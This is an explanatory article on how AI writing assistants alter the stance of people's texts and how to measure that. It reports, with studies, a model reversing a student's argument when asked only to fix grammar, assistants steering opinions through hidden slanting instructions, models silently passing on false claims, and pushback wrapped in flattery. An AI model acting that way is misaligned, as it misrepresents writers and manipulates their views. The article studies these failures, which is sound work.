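# Training AI writing assistants to preserve the writer's own stance

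## Writing assistants, stance and how the models are trained

An AI writing assistant is software that completes, drafts or rewrites text for a person. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. If the text expresses an opinion, the assistant can alter the opinion along with the wording. A text's stance is the position it takes on a question, including which side it takes, how strongly, how confidently and with what reservations. An assistant preserves stance when the finished text still takes the position the writer holds.

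Suppose a resident writes to the local paper about a proposed charge for driving into the town centre. (The letter and the three versions that follow it are invented illustrations.)

> I think we should probably charge drivers to come into the centre at rush hour. The air on Mill Street is bad and the buses are always stuck. I do worry about carers and people on night shifts, and I'd only back it if the money went to the buses.

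The resident asks an assistant to tidy this up. The result may exaggerate the view, a change known here as amplification:

> Our town must charge drivers who enter the centre at rush hour. The air on Mill Street endangers everyone who walks there, and every month we delay damages our health. Buses cannot run while cars block the road.

It may come out on the other side, as happens under redirection, when a model pulls texts toward one favoured position whoever the writer is:

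> A rush-hour charge would fall hardest on carers and night-shift workers, who often have no other way to travel. It may sound appealing, given the air on Mill Street and the slow buses, but the town should look for a fairer answer.

Or it may take no side at all, which is neutralisation:

> The proposed rush-hour charge raises important questions. Supporters point to cleaner air and faster buses, while critics note the cost to carers and shift workers. Any decision should weigh these concerns carefully.

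These letters are all fluent and keep to the resident's subject, so the change is easy to miss. The exaggerated letter leaves out the carers and the condition about bus money. The opposing letter's whole case comes from the resident's reservations. The neutral letter keeps most of the arguments but omits the verdict.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to edit student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A version of Claude, told to correct only the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The edit kept the claim that America was not ready, but the reason given for it now supported the opposite conclusion.

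### What the model receives

How much a model could know about the writer's stance depends on what the software passes to it. A completion model is a language model that continues, drafts or rewrites a person's text, and it gets very different material in each of these three common forms of help.

Inline suggestions appear at the cursor during writing, and the writer can accept, edit or ignore them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant of this kind, which typically offered a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds. The model works mainly from the text so far. If the resident has typed only "I think the rush-hour charge", the text doesn't show whether they support the charge, let alone their worry about carers, but the model still has to offer a continuation. Once the writer accepts it, later suggestions build on it.

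Drafting starts from a short input such as a rating, some notes or a one-line request. A rating of 70 out of 100 in favour of the charge shows which side the writer is on and roughly how strong the view is. It includes no reasons or conditions, and it doesn't show whether the writer is firmly convinced of a moderate view or unsure about a strong one. Bullet points give reasons, but usually not how much weight each one carries. The model still has to write a full paragraph, so it fills in the rest of the stance with whatever is typical of such paragraphs.

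When a model rewrites a finished draft, the draft already shows which side the writer takes, how strongly and how confidently, and with what reservations. If the rewrite shifts that stance, missing information can't be the cause unless the draft was unclear.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, compared these inputs. Each of 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and then wrote a full paragraph. The researchers passed one of the three inputs to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and the writer could edit the paragraph that came back. Other people then rated the human and AI-assisted paragraphs without knowing which was which. Across twenty 0-to-100 scales, the average gap between the two was 10.5 points when the model had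 seen only the number and, a little surprisingly, still 10.2 when it had seen the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the gap fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. The scales cover clarity, emotion and personality as well as political position, so these averages don't measure stance alone. The gap shrank as the model saw more of what the writer thought, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem, but the 5 or 6 points that remained suggest it is not the only cause.

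People also mix the forms. In the essay-writing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, some participants wrote an opening paragraph and had the model finish the essay, while others asked it for ideas, a critique or the entire text.

### How many people write this way

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025, less than three years after its launch in November 2022.

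Writing is no longer the main thing people do with ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which uses OpenAI's data files, reported that writing made up 34.1% of what consumers asked for in July 2024 but only 21.4% by September 2026. The total number of requests has grown a great deal, so the number of writing requests may not have fallen. The category includes translation, summaries and fiction as well as editing and personal messages, and nobody has published a count of how many of these texts argue for something. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts, which probably lowers the figure for business writing.

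About two-thirds of work-related writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to existing text, according to June 2025 data cited by Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University. Rewriting, where the writer's stance is best specified, therefore seems to be the usual case at work. However, the ChatGPT data don't include inline suggestions in email programs and word processors, which Bhat and colleagues regard as the most common way for AI suggestions to enter people's writing.

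A good deal of AI-assisted writing reaches the public. Pew Research Center ran a detection tool on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Detectors make mistakes, and the figure includes both pages that a model wrote and pages that a model heavily edited.

### From phone keyboards to chat assistants

Predictive text began as an aid for people with motor impairments and poor typists, then spread to everyone with a touchscreen. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) observed in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that Android phones and iPhones by then showed word suggestions by default and Gmail offered whole phrases. Designers mostly kept suggestions to between one and three words because longer ones took time to read. They wanted to make typing faster, and tested this by having people copy set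 sentences, which can't show whether suggestions affect what people choose to write. Large language models changed both the length and the purpose of suggestions. Assistants now propose arguments, write complete drafts and revise finished ones, inside word processors or in a separate chat window.

The question of content predates chat assistants. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied suggestions for restaurant reviews in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018). Their system learned from Yelp reviews, where good ratings outnumber bad ones, so they first rebalanced the data to include equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. The suggested phrases still leaned positive. At the beginnings of sentences, judges found the suggested phrase more positive than what the reviewer had written in 164 of 263 cases. The lean was weaker in mid-sentence, where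 the words already typed constrain what can follow, and single-word suggestions showed no clear lean.

The researchers then slanted the phrases on purpose, using a method called reranking, which generates many candidates and chooses among them by a score. For each position in the text, the software generated 400 candidate phrases and replaced the most likely ones with more positive or more negative alternatives, provided each alternative was at least 0.36 times as likely as the phrase it replaced. Thirty-eight people each wrote four reviews, two with each slant, of restaurants they had picked and rated beforehand. Judges scored every sentence for positive content from 0 to 2. Reviews written with the positive slant averaged 1.22 and those written with the negative slant averaged 0.98. This difference was about three-quarters as large as the effect of one more star in the writer's own rating.

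Negative content did not change detectably, perhaps because the "negative" suggestions were only less positive than the others and still slightly favourable on average. A more serious limit is that the experiment has no baseline of what each person would have written without suggestions. It shows that the slant of the suggestions affects the text, but not how far either version moved people from their own view. Participants also made more favourable comments about the positively slanted keyboard, an early sign that writers' approval does not always match how faithfully the text reflects their views.

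Arnold and colleagues added the missing comparison two years later, using a task that didn't involve opinions. They had 109 people write image captions with and without single-word suggestions. With suggestions, the captions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. For example, someone might write "man" instead of "baseball player".

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a small follow-up on film reviews, found that writers noticed the slant mainly when they disagreed with it. Those whose opinion matched the slanted suggestions mostly saw no bias until the researchers told them about it. One had thought the run of negative phrases meant the system knew the film was bad. A writer with a very low opinion of a film did notice the slant, and complained that negative views were coming out positive.

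### How a completion model is made

The 2018 keyboard used a table of counts to find the word that most often followed the last four words in the reviews. Current models instead use a neural network that can take in many pages of preceding text, but the goal of the first stage of training is still to predict what comes next. Developers feed the network a very large collection of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the collection.

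A model at this stage continues text the way similar text usually continues. It has no separate record of what the writer thinks, so the writer's view affects the output only to the extent that the words already on the page make some continuations more likely. When there are few words to go on, patterns in the training text determine the continuation.

Such a model is also awkward to use. Given "Improve this paragraph", it may well continue with a second instruction instead of an improved paragraph. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which people or other models write example requests with good responses, and the developers train the network on them by the same next-token method. The model then responds to the request with an improved paragraph. What counts as improved depends on the examples. If the people who wrote them habitually changed "I think we should probably" to "we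 must", the model will learn to do the same when it edits.

The last of the three stages uses preference data, records of which of two or more outputs people chose or rated higher. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single score, r. In the usual formulation the scores have to reproduce the raters' choices through this rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

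Equal scores imply an even split, and a lead of one point implies that raters would choose A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes responses to a large number of requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. For a request x and response y, the quantity to maximise is on average

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

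where π is the probability that the model now gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and β sets how expensive it is to drift. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd texts that score well and read badly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs of responses directly, and some have another AI model make the choices instead of people.

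Stance affects this procedure only through the raters' choices. Raters who see the original letter beside two rewrites can check them against it, if they are told to and are willing to take the time. If the model instead wrote two paragraphs from "70 out of 100 in favour", raters have little to check against and will probably choose the one that reads better. Röttger and colleagues think this stage is the most likely source of the distortions they measured, since raters may favour text that seems confident, well-informed and upbeat, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after it. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing computer code that passes its tests. They can check the stance of an opinion letter this way only if someone recorded the writer's view beforehand.

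An assistant's output also depends on its system prompt, a block of instructions that the company offering the product places ahead of the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. The prompt might set a polite tone, limit suggestions to ten words or require balance on political subjects, and a requirement for balance could by itself turn the resident's letter into the neutral version. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon because this doesn't change the model itself. Hidden instructions can be enough to give a model a slant. Bhat and colleagues prompted theirs to be either critical or positive about social media, and told their interviewees about the slant only after the interviews. When an assistant in everyday use shifts people's stances, the cause may therefore be the training, the system prompt or both, and testing the model without the product's instructions may give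 a different result from the one users get.

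## What it means to keep a writer's stance

The resident's letter about the rush-hour charge contains more than a vote in favour. Its strength is moderate: the resident wants a charge at busy times, not a ban on cars. The word "probably" signals limited confidence. The worry about carers and night-shift workers is a reservation, and so is the condition that the money goes to the buses. The letter also rests on two particular reasons, bad air and stuck buses. An assistant can leave the side alone and change most of the rest, as in this invented version:

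> Drivers should pay to come into the centre at rush hour. The council badly needs the money, and charges like this have worked in other cities.

This letter takes the same side as the original, for or against, but it brings up the council's finances, which the resident never mentioned. A councillor who acted on this letter could spend the money on anything.

The strength of a position is easy to confuse with the writer's confidence in it. Someone can be quite sure that a small charge is right, or be drawn to a total ban without being sure of it. When Röttger and colleagues had people rate opinion paragraphs, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 4.5 points more extreme and only 0.8 points less open to changing their minds. The ratings of extremity and confidence had a correlation of 0.60, so readers see the two as related but different, and neither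 rating can replace the other.

Editing can add reservations as well as remove them. When Claude edited the student essay on self-driving cars for grammar, it changed "perhaps America is not ready" to not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The student had set no such condition, and the new wording presupposes that self-driving cars will come.

Changes to the reasons are the hardest to spot. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed agreed with the assistant that social media does harm, but would probably have given a different reason. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal stories cut the words that link causes to effects and made the text more abstract. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes but mostly left their direction the same. Although those texts were stories rather than arguments, cutting "because" from an opinion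 letter removes the link between a reason and the conclusion it supports. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews of research papers gave less weight to clarity and significance than human reviews did, and more to reproducibility and scalability. They were comparing different reviews, though, so this doesn't show that any one reviewer's priorities changed.

Some requests require changes to the writer's content or emphasis. A resident who asks for a fifty-word version should expect to lose some content, and one who asks for a more forceful letter wants the position stated more strongly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, sets the sensible default that a model transforming a text should change nothing the user didn't ask it to change.

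### Separating redirection from amplification

Side and strength fit on one line, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If x is the baseline and y is the assisted text, the stance shift is

b = y − x

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, used this difference to compare social media posts before and after a model improved them. They illustrate the problem with a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and gets back a post urging everyone to embrace it. Suppose this is a shift of +0.10. A model that makes every text more forceful would produce it, as would one that makes every text more favourable to AI. To tell which kind of model it is, one has to give it posts by people who oppose AI in schools. The first kind would make those posts more hostile to AI, while the second would soften them.

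Let b+ be the average shift for drafts in favour and b− the average shift for drafts against. Then redirection, D, and amplification, A, are

D = (b+ + b−) / 2

A = (b+ − b−) / 2

A negative value of A is neutralisation.

| b+ | b− | D | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | Redirection: all drafts move toward "in favour" |
| +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | Amplification: each side becomes more extreme |
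| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | Neutralisation: both sides move toward the middle |
| +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.05 | Redirection and amplification together |

In the last row, one push moves every draft 0.07 toward "in favour" and another moves it 0.05 away from the middle. The two add up to 0.12 for supporters but nearly cancel for opponents, leaving 0.02. The table also shows why a single draft isn't enough to tell the effects apart. A shift of +0.10 in a supporter's draft fits both redirection and amplification, and the same shift in an opponent's draft fits both redirection and neutralisation.

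This is an arithmetical device, not a theory of what happens inside the model. Since b+ = D + A and b− = D − A, D and A hold exactly the same information as b+ and b−. A single cause can also affect both D and A. Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the assistant pulls every text part of the way toward one fixed point, which they call neutral although it needn't be the middle of the scale. Suppose the point is 0.7 and the pull covers a fifth of the distance. Supporters' drafts at 0.8 then shift by −0.02 and opponents' drafts at 0.2 shift by +0.10, so the same pull produces both redirection (D = +0.04) and neutralisation (A = −0.06).

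Averaging each side first matters when one side has more drafts. If 80 of 100 drafts are in favour and the model amplifies every draft by 0.10, the plain average of all the shifts is +0.06. This looks like redirection, but D is correctly zero.

The labels can also be wrong. If supporters' drafts fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and opponents' rose from 0.2 to 0.8, A would be −0.60, but the model would have switched both groups' sides, not neutralised them. Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid this in their main analysis by keeping only outputs that stay on the writer's side, reasoning that few users would post the others. Their results were similar without this restriction.

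D and A are averages, so errors on individual drafts can cancel out. If half the drafts on each side move by +0.20 and half by −0.20, then b+, b−, D and A are all zero, although the model has misstated every writer's view. The mean absolute shift, which is the average of |y − x|, is 0.20, so it detects these errors. A test of preservation should report D, A and the mean absolute shift. It should also check confidence, reservations and reasons separately, because this scale doesn't measure them.

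### Exaggerating a view and guessing one

People sometimes say that a model mirrors its user, which can refer to two faults. The model may exaggerate a view the writer has stated, or it may guess a view the writer hasn't stated, from a cue about who the writer is or from the first few words. If the resident mentions cycling to work and has typed only "I think the rush-hour charge", a continuation in favour of the charge may well be right, but it would still be a guess based on cyclists in general rather than a report of what this resident thinks.

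When someone asks a model for its own assessment, OpenAI's rules forbid it to change its answer just to agree with them. But a letter sent under the resident's name should express the resident's view, so agreeing with the user isn't itself a fault there. The letter fails if it goes further than the resident would, or if it expresses the view of an imagined resident instead.

When a model guesses writers' stances, the averages can look like amplification. Suppose 50 letter-writers mention that they drive to work and 50 that they cycle. Forty of the drivers oppose the charge and ten support it, while forty of the cyclists support it and ten oppose it. A model uses only these cues, shifting every driver's letter by −0.10 and every cyclist's by +0.10. Among the supporters, forty letters move up and ten move down, so b+ is +0.06. Among the opponents, ten move up and forty move down, so b− is −0.06,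 which gives D = 0 and A = +0.06. The model has pushed 20 of the 100 letters away from what their writers think, but the averages look like mild exaggeration. Calculating the figures separately for each group reveals the guessing, because D is −0.10 for drivers and +0.10 for cyclists, and A is zero for both.

The two faults also need different remedies. A model that exaggerates already has the information it needs and should stay closer to it. When a model guesses, it lacks information, which a chat assistant can get by asking the writer. OpenAI's rules recommend weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question, and for a letter to the paper one short question seems worth asking. An inline assistant can't easily ask, but it could hold back suggestions that take a side until the writer has taken one.

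### Writers who haven't decided

People can score 0.5 for different reasons. One resident sees strong reasons for and against the charge and is torn between them. Another hasn't thought about it. A third has considered it carefully and firmly supports a six-month trial before any decision. Röttger and colleagues labelled the midpoint of their rating scale "ambivalent", which best fits the first resident.

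For the resident who is torn, preservation means keeping the text undecided for the same reasons, with about the same weight on each. If the assistant changed "I can't get past what this would do to the night nurses, but I can't defend the air on Mill Street either" to "There are valid arguments on both sides," it would replace the resident's stance with a summary of the debate, yet the score would stay at 0.5. An unchanged 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has preserved the stance.

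Undecided drafts belong to neither side, so b+ and b− exclude them. They need their own average shift, along with the mean absolute shift. If a model moves half of them to 0.8 and half to 0.2, the average shift is zero, but every writer now appears to have decided.

An undecided writer may also want help deciding. The assistant can set out the arguments, as long as it leaves the conclusion to the writer and doesn't slip one into the draft. Sometimes the text isn't meant to express the writer's view, as when a student has to argue an assigned side in a debate. The assigned side is then the baseline for judging the text, even if the student is undecided.

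### What to compare the text with

So far x has been a given. In practice someone has to choose what it stands for, and the candidates don't always agree.

Writers can rate their own view quickly beforehand, and the rating doesn't depend on writing skill. But a rating only reports a view, while the assisted text expresses it, and the two can differ. A resident who feels 70 out of 100 in favour might, without any help, write a letter that readers would place at 60. If the assisted letter comes out at 70, it matches the rating but is ten points away from what the resident would have written.

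Notes give the reasons that a rating leaves out, but people tend to omit hedges from notes, so "air bad, buses stuck, carers?" doesn't show how much the question about carers matters to the writer.

An unaided paragraph has the same form as the assisted text, so the same readers can score both in the same way, and it can contain every component of stance. But it reflects the writer's skill as well as their view. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident, and by 2.6 points for those whose paragraphs had seemed among the most confident. The assistant may have given hesitant people a certainty they didn't have, or some of them may have been certain all along but written badly, in which case the assistant brought the text closer to their actual view. The paragraphs alone can't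 settle this, but asking people beforehand how sure they are would help.

The last candidate is endorsement, which means showing writers the finished text and asking if it says what they think. Writers have more authority than anyone else over what they believe, and many say that an AI version expresses their opinion better than their own. However, they answer after reading the AI text, which may have changed the opinion they are comparing it with. They may also agree with a sentence that isn't what they meant to say. Bhat and colleagues describe one participant who planned to write mostly about the positives of social media, then accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed having moved away from a neutral starting point and was fine with it. Endorsement would be stronger evidence if writers gave it after a delay, with their earlier words beside the new ones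 and the changes marked.

The best baseline for measuring a shift in stance is the writer's own text from before any AI involvement, with a rating and notes to help interpret it. For rewriting, the draft already provides this. Whether the writer endorses the change is a separate question. If endorsement were the baseline, any shift the writer approved of would, by definition, not count as a shift.

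### Whether there is a fixed stance to preserve

All of this assumes that the writer had a stance before using the assistant. Many people find out what they think by writing it down. The resident might begin a letter in favour of the charge, write a paragraph about the carers and end up against it, all without an assistant. In that case x records a stance that was still changing, and part of y − x may come from the writer's own thinking.

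Psychologists who study constructed preferences raise a more general version of this worry. They argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one, from whatever the question brings to mind. In the standard experiments, many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth. It's hard to say which answer is the real preference. Similarly, a rating, a set of notes and a paragraph might each produce a slightly different stance, with no underlying true one.

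The objection that people have no fixed stance before they write is weakest for rewriting, because the draft already contains the writer's thinking. It is strongest for inline suggestions, which can appear before the writer has finished forming an idea. Even then, researchers can detect the assistant's influence by randomly assigning people to write with or without it. Both groups work out their views by writing, so that process can't explain the difference if the assisted group ends up closer, on average, to the side the assistant favours. This comparison doesn't identify which writers the assistant swayed, or show that swaying them was wrong.

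Philosophical work on autonomy is more useful for judging whether it was wrong. On some accounts, a view is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. Historical accounts also require that the person would still accept the view after learning how they came to hold it. A view the resident reached by arguing with a friend about night-shift workers would normally pass this test, but one reached with an assistant that had hidden instructions to slant every suggestion might fail it, even if the resident likes the letter. OpenAI's position is closer to the historical accounts, since it treats forming opinions as a core part of autonomy and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, whether or not the user is satisfied afterwards.

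If people form their views partly by writing, that is also a reason for assistants to take more care, since suggestions probably have the most effect on people whose views are least settled. The objection does show that preserving a writer's stance can't mean making sure they finish with the opinion they started with. A resident who hears a good argument and changes their mind should get a letter that expresses the new view. But the assistant should change the letter's position only after the resident has changed their mind.

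### When the draft contains a false claim

Suppose the resident's draft also falsely states that Mill Street has the worst air in the country. Keeping the stance then conflicts with correcting the facts, because the claim is one of the resident's reasons for holding that stance.

The assistant could change the sentence to "the air on Mill Street is poor" without telling the resident. The letter would then be accurate, but its main reason would be weaker, and the resident might never find out or get the chance to reconsider. Models also make factual mistakes, and a wrong "correction" would put a falsehood under the resident's name.

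If an assistant complies silently, the writer's stance stays intact, but the false claim goes to the newspaper. Silent compliance seems to be common. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%. Of the claims a model had corrected alone, the share it let through inside a task ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1. Ignorance doesn't explain these failures, since the models had already corrected the same claims. The models may partly have been following instructions, because the task prompts discouraged unsolicited comments. Each claim also had up to ten versions of the task, and the median number of tries before a model complied was between one and four,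 so the rate for a single request may be lower. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The assistant could instead leave the sentence alone and tell the writer about the problem separately. In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user asks the model to add labels to a program that contains a likely bug. The model adds the labels, leaves the bug in place and mentions it underneath. Under the same rules, the model should do the task without comment if other software will use the output directly. A "rewrite" button that pastes its result straight into the document may have nowhere to put a comment, in which case even a good model can't warn the writer about false claims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision of the rules on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

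A comment helps only if the writer understands it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by asking for search terms or academic papers about false statements. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. In 29.4% of all replies, they mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the approval first. Some wrote that a statement "is false", others that it "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". An experiment with 300 people indicated that such ambiguous replies may leave the misconception in place. These were requests for study material, not for help with drafts, but a note that opens with "Great letter!" and suggests double-checking the Mill Street figure has the same weakness. It would be better to say first that the claim is false, and then that it is still in the letter.

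For minor errors, a visible correction is probably enough. *CLFEC* (2026), which deals with errors in Chinese professional writing, uses a proofreading prompt that tells the model to change only what is clearly wrong, leave a passage alone if correcting it would distort the meaning, and give a reason for each error. This suits a slip such as dating the Tokyo Olympics to 2020 instead of 2021, an example from *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026). That paper treats detecting and correcting an error as separate steps. When the argument depends on the false claim, the assistant should stop after detecting it and let the writer decide what to do.

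Some writers will keep the claim anyway. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should respect the user's decision once the user has understood the concern. People who think an assistant also has a duty to the letter's readers will find that too lenient. The idea of preserving stance can't settle this disagreement, because it covers only the assistant's duty to the writer. Most people, one hopes, would fix the sentence. The resident may then decide that poor air is reason enough for the charge, or that without the dramatic claim the charge isn't worth the trouble to carers. The letter should express whichever view the resident reaches, and the old draft is no longer the right baseline.

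## How stance preservation can be measured

To compute a stance shift, someone has to turn each text into a number, and the methods for doing this disagree about which texts are close. Take the resident's sentence "I think we should probably charge drivers to come into the centre at rush hour" and two invented rewrites:

> I think we should probably not charge drivers to come into the centre at rush hour.

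> On balance, motorists ought to pay if they want to enter town at the busiest times.

The first rewrite adds one word and reverses the stance. The second shares only "to", "the" and "at" with the original but mostly preserves the stance. A usable measure has to place the second rewrite closer to the original, but several popular measures place the first one at least as close.

### Edit distance

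The simplest measures count changes. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity ratio, which is 1 for identical texts. Adding "not" to the resident's sentence takes four insertions, counting the space, so the ratio is about 0.95. The share of text retained is even less useful here, because all 15 of the resident's words remain. The reworded sentence scores poorly on both measures.

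A small edit can also restore the writer's stance. Röttger and colleagues let writers change the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the edits were small, with a median ratio of 0.96. An edit of that size could be a corrected comma or a restored "probably". Edit distance is still worth recording because it is easy to compute, and a list of the changes shows a reviewer where to look. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) record each edit as a sequence of words kept, deleted, added or substituted.

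### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to place texts with related content close together. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. This score handles rewording far better than edit distance does, because "motorists" and "drivers" get similar vectors. But many opposites also get similar vectors, because the models learn about words from the words around them, and "is real" and "is a hoax" appear in much the same contexts.

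Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used a strong general-purpose model to score how similar other sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine newer models on a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity. Eight scored the headline closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, in one case by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth gave a tie. In a larger set of sentence pairs, the negation scored closer than the paraphrase about 23% of the time for pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent in meaning, and about half the time for pairs rated as roughly similar.

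This problem is worse in longer texts, because a single "not" is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a sentence of about fifty words saying that funding for some grants may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" produces a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but negating the sentence produces a higher similarity, 0.98.

Telling the model to attend to stance doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best of the three models, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on opposed pairs cut this to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Truong and colleagues also retrained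 their model, and the score for "is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. But their training examples treat a hedged sentence as a match for the plain one, so "I will probably go" counts as close to "I will go". A model trained this way should therefore be better at detecting reversals than at detecting the removal of a hedge like "probably", which it should do poorly.

Embedding similarity is therefore a reasonable check that a rewrite has stayed on topic. Ziegenbein and colleagues derived their similarity cutoff for acceptable edits, 0.6757, from a large collection of human edits, which is better than choosing a number arbitrarily. They used a different embedding model, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a negated sentence could probably score above that cutoff.

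### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference model takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers can run it in both directions between the original and the assisted text. If each text entails the other, they mean the same. A reversed verdict should show up as a contradiction, and a lost condition as entailment in one direction only. For example, if the assistant shortens "The charge is right if the money goes to the buses" to "The charge is right", the new sentence entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the new one.

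Two-way entailment suits single claims better than letters. A letter contains many claims, and even a careful edit tends to drop a detail, so many harmless rewrites would fail a strict test. Splitting the letter into claims helps, but someone then has to decide which of them belong to the stance. Entailment also captures little about emphasis, because a rewrite can keep every reason but move the most important one to the last line.

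Hedging also affects the scores. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on a related task, deciding whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim before and after an AI system reworded the claim. Accuracy mostly held up, but when the rewording was more cautious, all 11 models gave a higher probability of "supported", by 0.02 to 0.06 for claims that the evidence supported and 0.02 to 0.09 for claims that it refuted. Some increase makes sense, because a weaker claim is easier to support, but a stance test with a fixed cutoff would be most lenient toward rewrites that weaken the writer's claims.

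The same researchers asked four specialists whether 282 of the rewordings kept the original meaning, and the specialists judged that 81.8% did. They agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but agreed much less on which claims had changed, so even human judgment is an imprecise standard for individual claims.

### Stance classifiers

A stance classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as for or against something, and returns the probability that a new text is in favour. Tsirtsis and colleagues built theirs from five embedding models, each of which compares a text with the average vectors of the favourable and opposing texts. Both averages concern the same topic, so the topic largely cancels out and the comparison depends on how the two sides differ. This is why the method works even though embeddings handle "not" badly. The classifiers put 90.1% of single-sentence arguments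 and 86.6% of tweets on the correct side, with accuracy ranging from 82% on feminism to 93% on cloning. An error rate of 13% is a problem for counting reversals, because the classifier's mistakes could produce a false reversal in up to about one rewrite in eight.

A bigger worry is that the score measures how certain the classifier is of the text's side, not how strongly the text takes that side. "On balance I support a small charge" is mild, but it could score 0.95 because the side is unmistakable. If an assistant only makes muddled letters clearer, supporters' scores will rise and opponents' scores will fall, which looks just like amplification. Redirection is safer to measure with these scores, because extra clarity moves the two sides in opposite directions and mostly cancels out in D. The scores are least reliable for undecided letters. A classifier with only two labels has no category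 for them, and a score of 0.5 may mean that the writer is torn or that the classifier can't place the text.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score a text's stance without labelled examples for every topic. The researcher gives it the proposition, the text and a scale, such as 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and can ask separately about the writer's confidence, conditions and reasons. This makes language models the most flexible automatic measure, but researchers need to check their scores against human ratings.

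In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had nine models write arguments for assigned positions, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then inferred the position from each argument. The stance preservation rate is the share of inferred positions that match the assigned ones. Across 112 propositions, no model exceeded 0.7 in the standard set-up, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.593. The rate reflects errors in both writing the arguments and reading them.

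To separate writing errors from reading errors, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". The majority read all 20 of the arguments that were supposed to agree as disagreeing, which was an error in the writing. For arguments that were supposed to disagree, the majority saw plain disagreement while GPT-5.4 labelled them as strong disagreement. This was an error in the reading, but the model's labels alone would have made it look like exaggeration in the writing. Individual people matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. This 27-point gap is large, although the comparison covers a single proposition and somewhat favours the people, because each person's label counted toward the majority.

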